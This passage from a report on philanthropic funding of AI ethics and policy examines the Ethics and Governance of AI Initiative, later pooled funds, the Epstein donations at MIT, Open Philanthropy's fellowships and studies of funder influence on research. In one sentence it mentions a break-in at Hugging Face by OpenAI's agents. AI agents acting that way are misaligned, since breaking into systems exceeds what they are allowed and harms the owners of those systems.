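- Canada's government proposed that departments assess the risks of every automated decision system before using it. AI Now had developed a framework for such assessments.
- New York's city council passed a law in 2020 that makes the police publish a policy for each surveillance tool. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was one of several organisations that had campaigned for it over several years.
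- The same group and the ACLU of Pennsylvania argued in court that defendants should be able to challenge DNA software used against them. The court ordered the company to disclose its code to the defence.
- Massachusetts legislators changed a bill on risk assessment software for defendants awaiting trial after the two anchors urged them to study the subject further.
- Mozilla listed platform changes to which its fellows had contributed, including Twitter's ban on political advertising, but acknowledged that direct attribution was difficult.

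Some grantees thought that companies listened more readily to experiments than to criticism. CivilServant, a research group that tests ways to reduce online harassment, reported that its work had led the comment service Disqus to add features and send advice to hundreds of thousands of websites. CivilServant's founder, Nathan Matias, said that a company can easily use a finding that a given step reduces a problem by a given amount. Researchers at the University of Regina had a similar experience with experiments on misinformation. A unit of Google began testing their method, which prompts people to think about accuracy. The researchers also advised TikTok on an experiment but never learned the result.

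The Initiative did worst at building a community. Some interviewees thought one existed and that the anchors had helped to create it, while others thought computer science and social science had remained largely separate. The evaluators found no official effort to connect the funded projects. The programme also did not lead to lasting collaboration between the two anchors, although such collaboration had been a central reason for choosing two.

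The evaluators cite a ranking that put Harvard first and MIT third among academic institutions in AI to support their claim that the anchors lead in AI ethics. But the ranking counts research articles on AI in general, so it is poor evidence of leadership in AI ethics or of the effect of the initiative's funding.

### How much the evaluation can show

The Miami Foundation managed the programme and chose its evaluators, so it had some interest in a favourable report. The evaluators thank one Miami Foundation employee and one from Knight Foundation for their help throughout. Their language is often warm, as when they call the community building a "valiant effort". But they also published unfavourable findings on the dominance of universities, the lack of collaboration and the grantees with nothing beyond outputs. They left each donor to decide whether the results were good enough.

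A bigger problem is that most of the evidence came from organisations that had received money. At least 28 of the 30 interviews were with people from these organisations. The report quotes Martin Tisné of Luminate and Eric Sears of the MacArthur Foundation, who may be the other two interviewees. If so, the only outside views came from foundations, one of which was a donor. The evaluators don't report interviewing any of the officials, judges or company staff whom the grantees hoped to influence. Grantees also wrote most of the documents, for the organisation that was paying them.

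Grantees have a reason to exaggerate their influence, but some may have understated it. Meedan, which makes fact-checking software, told the evaluators that its influence on companies was "somewhat underreported". Confidentiality agreements prevented some grantees from describing changes, and companies often did not tell researchers what they had done with their advice. The interviews covered 25 grantees, which partly makes up for the low response to the survey.

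As with the conferences, the evaluation had no comparison group, so it cannot show what would have happened without the money. Rejected applicants to the open call would have been a natural choice, especially those who narrowly missed a grant. If several of them found other money and did equally well, the Initiative's contribution would look smaller. The other two routes had no rejected applicants, so their informal selection process also made the programme harder to evaluate. The Initiative planned no test of its own effects, which is a little odd given that it paid for careful experiments on misinformation and harassment.

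Writing the theory of change afterwards also created a risk that the evaluators, who already knew what had happened, would build it around the successes. This risk was limited by the founding documents, which recorded aims from 2017 such as influencing policy and creating the "common roof", and the evaluators found the second of these only partly achieved. But because the Initiative had set no targets, it is impossible to say whether the donors expected more or fewer than ten grantees with policy changes, or whether $23 million should have produced more.

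The evaluation is still useful because it gives the amounts of individual grants, records failures as well as successes, and names enough cases for others to check. It is evidence that the Initiative helped some projects that later influenced policy, but it cannot be used to estimate how much policy changed because of the $23 million.

### What later pooled funds did

Etulain and colleagues made three main recommendations. Future funds should aim for variety among institutions, methods and countries, for example by surveying the field before choosing grantees or by capping grants to any one type of institution. Funds should also define the community they want to build and bring their grantees together. Finally, they should decide at the start how to measure results, then review those results every three or six months.

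Two later pooled funds offer a comparison.

| | Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative | European AI & Society Fund | Humanity AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2017 | 2020 | 2025 |
| Money | $23.3 million awarded | €13.6 million awarded by 2026 | $500 million pledged over five years |
| Use of open calls | 3 percent of grant money | A regular way of choosing grantees | $10 million of the first $18 million in pooled grants |
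| Countries | Mostly the US | 27 European countries | US only in the first open call |
| Main recipients | Universities | Campaign and social justice groups | Nonprofits, with a preference for community-led work |

The European AI & Society Fund cannot have taken its original design from the evaluation, because it opened two years earlier as the European AI Fund. It may have responded to some of the same problems. Its first grants totalled €1.55 million and went to 16 organisations, according to the King Baudouin Foundation's *Strengthening the voice of civil society in debate on AI*. The Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* lists the Hewlett Foundation and an initiative of the Omidyar Group among its partners, so some of the Initiative's donors were also involved in the Fund.

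The fund did survey its field, though only after it had begun. The European AI Fund's *How to fund public interest work around AI in Europe?* (2021) mapped the organisations working on AI, their need for money and the strategies of other foundations. The survey came 18 months into the fund's life and drew on discussions with campaigners, policy specialists and funders, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *how to fund public interest work around AI in Europe?*

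Open calls brought in many applicants. The European AI & Society Fund's *What we learnt from the Ecosystem Grants Programme open call* (2023) reports 143 applications for 14 grants in 2022 and 159 for seven smaller grants in 2023. Its *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* (2026) reports 325 proposals for 15 grants in 2025 on holding people accountable for harm from AI. About three-quarters of those applicants worked mainly on social justice rather than technology. The fund said the 2023 call had reached groups it would not otherwise have found, which fits what happened in the Initiative's much smaller call.

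The open calls made a lot of work for applicants and staff. In 2025, 310 applicants wrote proposals that were not funded. In 2023 the fund's small team had promised decisions within a month and could not give rejected applicants detailed feedback. It also found that an open call for €200,000 took nearly as much work as one for €2 million if the same number of people applied. That workload is the best argument for the Initiative's informal method, at least for small grants.

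The European AI & Society Fund's *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations redirecting AI* announced two more years of funding for groups it already supported. A newer call, described in the fund's *Building Narrative Power*, excludes organisations that will already be receiving a grant in 2027, partly to find new ones. Using both methods seems sensible, since campaigns on European law can last for years and a fund that only renewed grants would soon stop finding new groups.

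According to the European AI & Society Fund, every donor has a place on the steering committee, which helps set the fund's direction. The fund has no anchor institutions, so no recipient has the double role that Harvard and MIT had. People still move between funders and grantees. Guillermo Beltrà of Luminate, who co-chairs the committee, used to lead the policy team at Access Now, one of the fund's grantees. Fanny Hidvégi, who told the Initiative's evaluators about Access Now's success, now works for the Omidyar Group's AI initiative. Access Now was an obvious candidate for a grant on European digital rights, so these links are not a sign of favouritism, but they do suggest that open calls do not remove the influence of personal networks.

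The European AI & Society Fund has done much more than the Initiative to bring its grantees together. Health Action International, which campaigns on access to medicines, learned at early grantee meetings how important the EU's planned AI law was, and built an advocacy programme around it. After a meeting in November 2022, several grantees began working together on health data. But Friends of the Earth Europe, which was working on technology in farming, found it hard to collaborate with the others because its subject was so different. These examples come from the fund's *Impact report* (2023).

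The European AI & Society Fund's *Strategy 2026-2030* aims to "break the stranglehold of tech corporations" and return control of AI to the public. Like the themes that Minderoo set for its universities, such a clear mission may put off people who see the problem differently. The clarity that the evaluators recommended can therefore strengthen the selection effect. The Network of European Foundations, which hosts the fund, reported that the fund was still working out how to put the strategy into practice by mid-2026.

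The European AI Fund began measuring its work earlier than the Initiative did, but its evidence improved less. It had criteria early enough to organise its first grantees' mid-term reports around them, and in a summary it recorded problems, such as difficulty recruiting experts, while the work was still going on. Its 2023 impact report also follows set objectives and indicators. But the fund wrote the report itself and relied on what grantees told it, so the report is less independent than the evaluation of the Initiative. All the grantees reported that the money had increased their capacity, so this measure cannot show which grants worked best.

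The impact report contains one piece of outside support. Brando Benifei, one of the two members of the European Parliament leading its work on the AI law, publicly acknowledged the role of campaigns by two grantees in the debate on facial recognition. Parliament then voted for a ban on biometric identification as its negotiating position, but the final law of 2024 allowed the police some exceptions.

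Humanity AI is far larger. Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025) announced it on 14 October, with ten American foundations as members. Omidyar Network and the MacArthur Foundation lead it, and Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors is the fiscal sponsor. The $500 million is not comparable with the Initiative's $27 million because it includes grants that each member chooses and makes separately. Only part goes into a common pool, and the announcement did not give the amount.

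The first pooled grants came in 2026 and totalled just over $18 million, less than 4 percent of the $500 million. According to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, $8 million went to chosen organisations and $10 million was set aside for an open call. Ten of the chosen organisations, including AI Now, received $500,000 each, and Data & Society received $3 million to lead a project on how communities can have a say in AI. AI Now and Data & Society had both been grantees of the Initiative, and together they received 44 percent of the $8 million. They may have been chosen because many years of this work have made them good at it, but established groups again had an advantage in the funding that was not open to applications.

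Humanity AI (2026) opened the call on 10 September, with a deadline of 21 October. It offered grants of $75,000 to $1 million for up to three years and sought applicants who had not previously seen themselves as having a role in AI. The *Open Call for Proposals* excludes projects that are mainly research unless they also advance community leadership and action. This almost reverses the priorities of the Initiative, which gave most of its money to universities.

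The call follows the advice on institutional variety but not on geography, because it is limited to American organisations working with American communities. The Initiative gave at least a little money to other countries. Humanity AI's launch and first grant announcements also set out subjects and goals but no measures of success. If the foundations wait until the five years are over to choose measures, the next evaluators will also have to reconstruct a theory of change, for a programme about twenty times the size of the Initiative.

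## First-hand accounts and press investigations of funders' influence

Rodrigo Ochigame had less reason than the grantees to speak well of the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative. He worked for 14 months, until August 2019, as a graduate student researcher in Joichi Ito's AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab. That December he published his account, *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019), in The Intercept.

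### Ochigame's claim

Ochigame argues that talk of "ethical AI" served an effort by technology companies to avoid binding law. He distinguishes three ways a government can treat a technology: leave companies to follow voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that cost them little, or restrict or ban the technology. In his view, companies accept the first two and fight the third, and most well-funded academic work on AI ethics helps them by limiting itself to principles and adjustments.

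Ochigame's main example is facial recognition. In 2019 San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville, Massachusetts, passed strict bans. Microsoft meanwhile lobbied, most notably in Washington state, for milder laws that would require tests for bias. Ochigame adds that a big company may even prefer a mild law to no law, because it can afford the specialists needed to comply and smaller rivals can't.

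In April 2019 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger had made a similar accusation of "ethics washing", according to Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019). He meant that companies paid for academic work to create an illusion of action and so stall real regulation. Ochigame extended this charge from companies to a fund whose donors were foundations and wealthy individuals, so it matters which of his evidence concerns the companies and which concerns the fund.

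### His evidence about the Partnership on AI

The best evidence concerns the Partnership on AI, which technology companies founded and which the MIT Media Lab had joined. In November 2018 the Partnership's staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement on a California bill that would end cash bail and expand the use of software that scores the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. The staff wrote that there was "room to impact this legislation".

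Ochigame and his colleagues had concluded from their research that courts should not use such software. The Partnership's draft set out minimum requirements for using it responsibly, such as checking for biased data and training the users. In emails to Ito and others, one colleague objected that the draft treated the matter as a technical problem that better data could fix. Another wrote that the presence of MIT and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) made the Partnership look legitimate, although no nonprofit had any power in it. That is one insider's opinion, but it bears on how much the paying members decide, which Leibowicz left open in defending the Partnership.

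The Partnership made a concession in its final statement, noting that many experts think a court can never justly detain someone on a score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame calls this concession meek and says it was easy to make because none of the major companies in the Partnership sold such software. This seems right, but it weakens his argument a little. If the companies had no product to protect, their commercial interests don't obviously explain why the draft was mild. Perhaps they wanted a precedent for technologies they did sell, such as facial recognition.

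Ito privately agreed with much of the criticism, but the Media Lab stayed in the Partnership. He wrote to David Siegel, a hedge fund manager who sat on MIT's governing body, that the Partnership's members "water down stuff we try to say" about risk scores. In January 2019 Ochigame attended a meeting where Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, the Partnership's founding co-chair, discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had turned into "whitewashing", though they said their original intentions had been nobler. Neither man responded to a request for comment on the article.

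These messages are good evidence because Ito wrote them privately and was criticising an organisation his own lab belonged to. But Ochigame chose which lines to quote, and the Partnership's staff may have had reasons for their draft that he did not know.

### His evidence about the fund

There is much less evidence about the foundation-backed fund. Its first director, Tim Hwang, had led Google's global public policy work on AI. The fairness conference it helped start also took money from Google, Facebook and Microsoft. Companies often cited research the fund had supported, as did a US Defense Department advisory board that included several technology executives. Reid Hoffman, one of the two largest donors, sat on Microsoft's board.

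All this shows that the donors, the companies and the scholars moved in the same circles. None of it shows a donor asking for a change to a project or a grantee dropping a finding. When Ochigame and his colleagues urged Ito to leave the Partnership, they argued that the fund's money made him free to do so, and as far as the emails show, Ito himself chose to stay. Ochigame describes the fund as "supported largely by the Knight Foundation", but Knight had promised less than a fifth of the total. He also acknowledges that most of the money came from Hoffman and Pierre Omidyar.

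The Intercept, which published one of the harshest attacks on the fund, disclosed that Omidyar, one of the fund's two largest donors, also funded the publication.

The fund's grants fit Ochigame's claim only in part. The fund helped pay for the ACLU of Massachusetts's campaign for outright bans on government face surveillance. Ochigame mentions the ban in Somerville, Massachusetts, but not this grant. The grant was about 2 percent of what the fund awarded, so it can't refute a claim about most well-funded work. But a fund that existed to prevent restrictive laws would hardly have paid for a campaign to pass them. The research that led Ochigame's group to oppose risk scores also came from one of the fund's anchor institutions.

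Other grants fit Ochigame's account better. Amazon's adoption of a bias test from Oxford, which the fund's evaluators counted as a success, is the kind of technical adjustment he describes. He and the evaluators could agree on the facts of that case and still disagree about whether the result was good.

Ochigame calls some of the research "useful and nuanced", especially in the humanities and social sciences. He gives no count to support his claim about the majority. He also asks how five companies shaped so much academic work so quickly, without considering that scholars may have had other reasons to take up the subject. For example, ProPublica's 2016 investigation of risk scores drew attention to the software his group later studied, and no company had wanted that attention.

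### Ito's money from Jeffrey Epstein

Ochigame stopped working at the lab the day Ito apologised for taking money from Jeffrey Epstein, a financier who had pleaded guilty in 2008 to procuring a minor for prostitution. Federal authorities arrested Epstein again on sex-trafficking charges in July 2019, and he died in custody that August.

The Tech, MIT's student newspaper, credited BuzzFeed News with reporting a $50,000 gift from 2012 in *MIT received thousands in donations from Epstein Interests* (2019). Ito had told at least one colleague about his own ties a few days earlier. In *On me, and the Media Lab*, Zuckerman (2019) describes a conversation on 9 August in which he learned of gifts, visits and investments, and he decided to leave the lab. In *My apology regarding Jeffrey Epstein*, published on 15 August, Ito admitted that he had approved gifts to the lab and had let Epstein invest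 in his private funds. Nathan Matias, whose research group CivilServant had a grant from the AI fund, also decided to leave. In *Leaving the MIT Media Lab*, Matias (2019) wrote that he could not with integrity study how to protect women and others from online abuse at a place with such a relationship with Epstein.

On 6 September *The New Yorker* published former employees' allegations about the donations and Epstein's visits. The next day Ito resigned and MIT's president ordered an outside inquiry, which he announced in *Fact-finding and action on the Media Lab* (Reif, 2019).

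The law firm Goodwin Procter interviewed 59 people and collected more than 610,000 emails and other documents. Braceras, Chunias and Martin (2020), in *Report Concerning Jeffrey Epstein’s Interactions with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology*, counted ten donations from Epstein totalling $850,000, nine of them made after his conviction. Six of the ten, totalling $525,000, went to the Media Lab between 2013 and 2017, and none of those six was for the AI fund.

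The lab began vetting Epstein in March 2013, shortly after Ito met him at a conference. Ito asked his staff to look Epstein up in MIT's donor database. One of them warned Ito that the lab perhaps should not work with Epstein, and sent him Epstein's Wikipedia entry, which described the conviction. Ito then did a web search and asked influential people for their opinion. Several knew Epstein personally, including Nicholas Negroponte, the lab's co-founder, who was in favour. Ito told the investigators that Epstein's friends had vouched for Epstein's character, and that this had largely convinced him.

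Epstein's first $100,000 arrived in May. Jeffrey Newton, then MIT's head of fundraising, said he told Ito in June that MIT would not take it. Newton recalled that Ito suggested ways round this, such as having Epstein swap donations with someone else's foundation to hide where the money came from. Newton and two other vice presidents then agreed, as a compromise, that MIT would keep the gift and accept more, provided that the gifts were relatively small, unrestricted and recorded as anonymous, and that Epstein did not publicise them.

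Ito and senior administrators both concealed the money. The administrators made anonymity a condition of accepting it, and nobody the investigators asked could remember MIT making any other donor anonymous on its own initiative.

The conditions did not work. Epstein advertised his support for MIT on his websites, and in 2014 his foundation claimed credit for two gifts it never made. Ito and others let him visit the campus at least nine times. Although the gifts were supposed to be unrestricted, $300,000 supported a researcher whom Epstein had introduced to Ito, and the lab hired him in large part because Epstein subsidised the cost. This is more direct evidence of a donor's influence on an academic institution than anything Ochigame reports about the AI fund.

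Ito also had a private interest in the relationship. Epstein put $250,000 into a company formed to sell technology developed at MIT and $1 million into an investment fund that Ito managed. Together, these investments were more than twice what Epstein gave the lab. The person best placed to judge the donor was therefore also taking money from him, which is probably the case's clearest lesson for other institutions. Ito had also pointed to Harvard's acceptance of Epstein's money. In November 2013 he heard that Harvard had refused to let one of its professors accept money from Epstein, but Braceras and colleagues found no evidence that he told anyone at MIT.

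The investigators concluded that accepting Epstein's money broke no rule, because MIT had no policy on controversial donors, but they found "collective and significant errors in judgment". According to MIT News' *MIT releases results of fact-finding on engagements with Jeffrey Epstein*, the university set up two committees on gifts and outside engagements, and had three senior officials review significant gifts in the meantime. The inquiry also corrected press reports that MIT's database marked Epstein as "disqualified". He never was, and the label only means that a donor is inactive. In Quillette's *Jeffrey Epstein’s Money Tainted My Workplace* (2020), a former employee of the lab complained that *The New Yorker* had greatly exaggerated the employee's role. These errors don't affect the main finding, which rests on MIT's own emails.

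By 2019 Ito ran one of the fund's two anchor institutions and sat on the board of Knight Foundation, one of its donors. He also told Ochigame that he informally advised Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, on which AI ethicists Schmidt's foundation should support. Ito's recommendation could therefore help or harm a scholar with several funders at once. He was also vetting donors largely by asking the donors' friends about them.

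The case drew attention again in early 2026, when the US Justice Department released millions of documents about Epstein. More than 4,000 emails in the release showed his close ties with Ito, according to The Japan News' *Joichi Ito’s Japan Government Role Uncertain Amid Fresh Epstein Scrutiny* (2026). Ito was then advising the Japanese government on a $407 million plan for a technology campus in Tokyo, and some American and Japanese universities had already avoided involvement in the plan because of him. Ito (2026) replied that MIT's senior leaders had approved the gifts and that he had broken no law or policy. He also announced that he would leave two government advisory roles. MIT's senior leaders did approve the gifts, although its governing board had singled out Ito's "central role" in bringing Epstein into the university.

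### Politico's investigation of Open Philanthropy

In October 2023, Politico published the best-known press investigation of AI policy funding, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023). It described how Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen people who worked on AI in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of the money it covered was on the public record.

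The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Politico said Open Philanthropy "effectively created" in 2022. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*, Horizon trains people with technical knowledge and helps them find posts for one or two years. The host does not pay the expert's salary, an arrangement that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to make. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group.

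The three senators who worked most closely with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed requiring companies to get a licence to work on advanced AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Defense, Homeland Security and State Departments, and at CSET.

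Bordelon also documented ties between the funder and two AI companies:

- Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. The year before, OpenAI's Sam Altman had led a $50 million investment in Asana, Dustin Moskovitz's software company.
- Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021.
- Luke Muehlhauser, who had investigated the CSET grant for Open Philanthropy, was one of Anthropic's four board members.
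- Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.
- Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, now ran the think tank RAND and had joined the trust that helps to govern Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had given RAND $15.5 million that spring, to spend at his discretion.

Nobody quoted in the article disputed these facts. The argument was about two inferences that Politico and its sources drew from them.

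One criticism was that the network was turning Washington's attention from present harms to distant catastrophes. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said legislators might neglect bias, misinformation, and threats to privacy and copyright. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought Congress would pay attention to AI only once, so choosing the wrong focus could have serious consequences. RAND's spokesman answered that analysts can discuss catastrophic risks and other effects at the same time. He and Venkatasubramanian may both be right, since analysts have more time for the subject than Congress does.

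The other inference was that the policies Open Philanthropy favoured would help the companies it had ties to. Raji argued that licensing would entrench the few firms able to cope with it. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that rules for the most advanced systems would burden those same firms and leave small ones alone. Politico reported that many experts disagreed with him. Altman had called for licensing, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had publicly opposed it. This division makes it less likely that Open Philanthropy was simply serving the companies it had ties to, though it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Moskovitz promised that any profit from Anthropic would go to philanthropy, and Levine said that Muehlhauser had no financial stake in the company.

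Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said that the fellowship did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks or send fellows to particular congressional offices. Levine said that Open Philanthropy had played no active part in choosing or placing them. But in an August 2022 document that Bordelon found, Open Philanthropy said that the programme would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests" in catastrophic risks. It also said that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Even if nobody applied a test, selection seems likely to have favoured people who shared those interests, at least in the first group. Zwetsloot did not answer when asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

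The fellows' effect is harder to determine. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan. Senator Martin Heinrich's office said the senator made the decisions and senior staff supervised the fellow. Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI, and the Senate Commerce Committee's fellow had mostly worked on the CHIPS and Science Act. Politico did not trace any passage of a bill to a fellow, so "took over Washington" greatly overstates the evidence.

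The best evidence of an attempt to influence legislation concerns a RAND researcher rather than a fellow. In April 2023, the month RAND received its first grant of that year, Jeff Alstott sent a detailed licensing proposal to several people at Omidyar Network. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients not to post it publicly online. RAND said he made this request because the text was not final, and that the grants did not affect its recommendations. Alstott had worked with Matheny in the White House, so he may well have held these views before RAND received the grants.

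Other outlets simplified the story. Fortune (2023) wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence. That word might describe Alstott's proposal, but it does not describe the fellowship, because Horizon named its fellows and their hosts on its website, where Politico found many of them.

The programme continued despite the publicity. *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, the Horizon Institute for Public Service's call for its 2026 group, advertised a community of more than 85 fellows and alumni. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, says that everyone who finished the fellowship stayed in policy or public service. This is an excellent result for a funder that wanted to build a field, and it also means that who is selected matters for longer than the fellows' one or two years in the post.

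### Criticism in 2026

Ochigame had accused philanthropic funders of helping companies avoid regulation, but by 2026 prominent critics were accusing funders of helping to bring it about. In *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*, Mizell (2026) reported for Fox News that critics saw a coordinated campaign of "AI doomerism" by groups with ties to Moskovitz. Two days later, in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) reported for the *Washington Examiner* that allies of Anthropic were backing organisations that warned about AI. These accusations concern different donors from Ochigame's, so they don't contradict his, but they suggest that critics judge a funder's independence partly by whether they like the policies its grantees support.

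Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, also faced criticism for grants unrelated to AI. Fox News' *Philanthropy group ripped for bankrolling 'radical' defund the police, anti-ICE groups* listed millions of dollars in grants to groups that wanted to cut police budgets or end cash bail. A spokesperson replied that the grants were meant to improve public safety, reduce government spending and keep families together, and that the organisation had stopped making them in 2021. An AI think tank that depends on one funder can face criticism for that funder's other grants, even if it had no part in them.

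The financial links that Politico described have become more important. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient Giving supports Redwood Research with a $36 million grant. Redwood is a nonprofit that investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the company Hugging Face. The next wave of funding, which Stan estimates at $40 billion a year, depends on two AI companies going public. If that happens, much of the money for checking AI companies will come from people who got rich by owning them. These donors could still fund harsh critics, but their wealth would depend on the companies those critics want to restrain.

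Companies and their owners also spend on politics directly. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), by the election-law group Campaign Legal Center, counts more than $180 million given by AI companies, executives and investors to political groups ahead of the 2026 congressional elections. That is nearly eight times what the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative awarded in total. Foundations are therefore not the biggest private influence on AI policy, but this is a weak defence of them, because voters choose neither the foundations nor the companies.

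### Whether foundations can justify this power

The objection from democracy can be made without showing that a donor corrupted anyone. A company that displeases its customers loses sales, and a politician who displeases voters can lose office, but a foundation that pays for bad policy advice faces neither penalty. In the US, the donor can usually also deduct the gift from taxable income, so other taxpayers bear part of the cost of a choice they had no say in.

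The political philosopher Rob Reich takes this objection seriously in *Just Giving* (2018), but he thinks a democracy can still have good reason to allow foundations. Because nobody can vote foundations out or stop buying from them, they can pay for risky experiments in social policy that take many years to show results. Companies avoid such experiments because they bring no profit, and elected governments avoid them because voters want results sooner. When an experiment works, the public can decide through its government whether to adopt it.

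The AI programmes partly met this condition. The earliest grants funded work that others had neglected, but this was less true within a few years. Congress had its own AI commission before CSET opened. The Intercept reports that in 2019 Facebook gave $7.5 million for an AI ethics centre in Munich, and Amazon joined the US National Science Foundation in a $20 million programme on fairness. By then it was hard to say that companies and governments were avoiding research on AI ethics in general. They were still unlikely to fund a campaign to ban face surveillance, so the grant for that campaign is one of the easiest to defend on Reich's terms.

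Open Philanthropy's concern with catastrophe fits Reich's argument surprisingly well, because distant and uncertain risks are what elections and markets handle worst. The critics in Politico's reporting objected to its focus on such risks. If they are right that the risks are science fiction, the money was wasted, but Reich's argument allows for some waste. It is harder to reconcile with the critics' more serious worry, that attention to these risks crowds out other subjects in Congress.

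The programmes look weaker as experiments. The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative had no targets, and Open Philanthropy renewed CSET's funding but published almost nothing about what it had learned, so its experiment could hardly guide public policy.

Placed fellows are the most difficult case because they help prepare decisions before the public sees them, whereas a city council votes on a ban in public and voters can punish it. The senator a fellow works for is still answerable and can ignore the advice, as Heinrich's office pointed out, but voters can take the fellow into account only if they know who pays. David Skaggs, a former board chair of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Bordelon that there should be full disclosure. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight wanted to go further and keep fellows away from any issue on which their funder has policy interests.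 Applied strictly, his rule would stop an AI funder from placing anyone to work on AI, and it might also force other science fellowships to close. Disclosure seems more practical, and Horizon already does part of it by publishing the names.

Zwetsloot said he hoped Congress and the agencies would one day have enough experts of their own and no longer need fellowships like his. That would be close to Reich's model, in which a foundation tries something out and the government then pays for it. This has happened at least once on a small scale, when the Senate Commerce Committee hired its Horizon fellow full-time.

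## Counts, interviews and experiments on whether funding changes research

Ochigame could describe one lab from the inside, but he could not know what scholars elsewhere would have written with different funding. Counts, interviews and experiments can cover many more people. Most of them examine funding from companies or governments, so their results apply only indirectly to foundations.

### How money can shape findings

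A funder can shape research by choosing whom to support or which questions to pay for, and the tobacco industry did both. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) reports that the industry's research council had spent more than $130 million by 1986 on research that led to nearly 2,600 papers. Most of the money went to subjects other than the health effects of smoking. The people who chose the projects, often lawyers, rejected any proposal that accepted nicotine as addictive. They also looked for research that blamed lung cancer on other causes, such as keeping pet birds. Much of the science was sound, and the industry could benefit from it without anyone faking a result.

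A funder can also influence research by commenting on drafts. The Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money*, a 2025 brief on American think tanks, recounts how the Atlantic Council let the ambassador of the United Arab Emirates comment on a draft report about Iran. The report's author accepted some of the smaller changes but kept the main argument. Barry Pavel, who ran the centre responsible, said the think tank discussed such matters with companies, governments and individuals, but "not as much with foundations, they don't really weigh in like that". This is one person's remark about one think tank, but it fits the rest of this history, which has much better evidence of foundations choosing people than of foundations correcting drafts.

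Self-censorship and the hope of another grant are harder to observe. After the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, the Center for American Progress drafted a statement calling for consequences for Saudi Arabia. The center had previously received more than $500,000 a year from the United Arab Emirates, a Saudi ally. It removed that demand after an email exchange among its experts. The Emirates may have said nothing about the statement, and the experts may simply have thought the milder version wiser.

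Interviews are probably the best way to study such cases. For *No such thing as a free donation?*, Egeland and Pelopidas (2022) interviewed grant managers and current and former staff of think tanks that work on nuclear weapons policy. One grant manager said that recipients know they might lose the next grant if they are "very disloyal". A former analyst called the work "a kind of propaganda". Such admissions are believable because they embarrass the people who make them.

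But people who left a think tank unhappily may be more eager to talk, and interviews can't show how common the problem is. All 45 think tanks in the sample acknowledged money from nuclear contractors or from governments with an interest in keeping nuclear weapons, so Egeland and Pelopidas had none without such money to compare them with.

### Influence and selection: a worked example

Suppose that 100 researchers study AI policy. Seventy favour technical fixes, such as testing software for bias, and 30 favour bans. A foundation that prefers technical fixes gives grants to 20 of the 70. All the funded researchers then favour fixes, compared with 50 of the 80 unfunded researchers, or 62.5 percent. A count would show a gap of 37.5 percentage points between the two groups, although nobody has changed their mind.

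If the foundation instead picks its 20 researchers by lottery, on average 14 will favour fixes and six will favour bans. If three of the six then adopt the funder's view in the hope of another grant, 17 of the 20 will favour fixes, or 85 percent, compared with 70 percent of the unfunded researchers. This gap is only 15 points, less than half the first one, but in this case the money changed what people said. We can therefore infer very little about influence from the size of a gap.

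Selection can still change a field. Go back to the first version, and suppose that a grant lets each funded researcher write two papers while everyone else writes one. The field now produces 120 papers:

20 × 2 + 50 + 30 = 120

Of these, 90 favour technical fixes, so their share has risen from 70 to 75 percent. It would rise further if unfunded researchers left for other jobs. An official who reads the literature would see more support for such fixes and might reasonably take it for a growing expert consensus.

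To separate the two effects, a researcher would need to know what grantees thought before they were funded, or to compare them with applicants who narrowly missed a grant. The programmes in this history rarely produced such data.

### The Grey Hoodie Project

"The Grey Hoodie Project", which Abdalla and Abdalla first posted in 2020, is the best-known count of funding in AI ethics. The title refers to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry scheme to recruit friendly scientists. The paper counts only money from technology companies, so a professor with large foundation grants and no company money appears as unfunded.

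The study covered tenure-track research professors of computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Professors counted as working on ethics if they had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020. They counted as funded if a website or CV listed any grant or award from one of 14 companies at any point in their careers. A wider measure added graduate funding and any employment, including internships.

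| Group | Professors | Funding known | Funded by a company | Any financial tie, where known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 267 | 149 | 77 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Working on AI | 135 | 83 | 48 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| At least one ethics paper | 49 | 33 | 19 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

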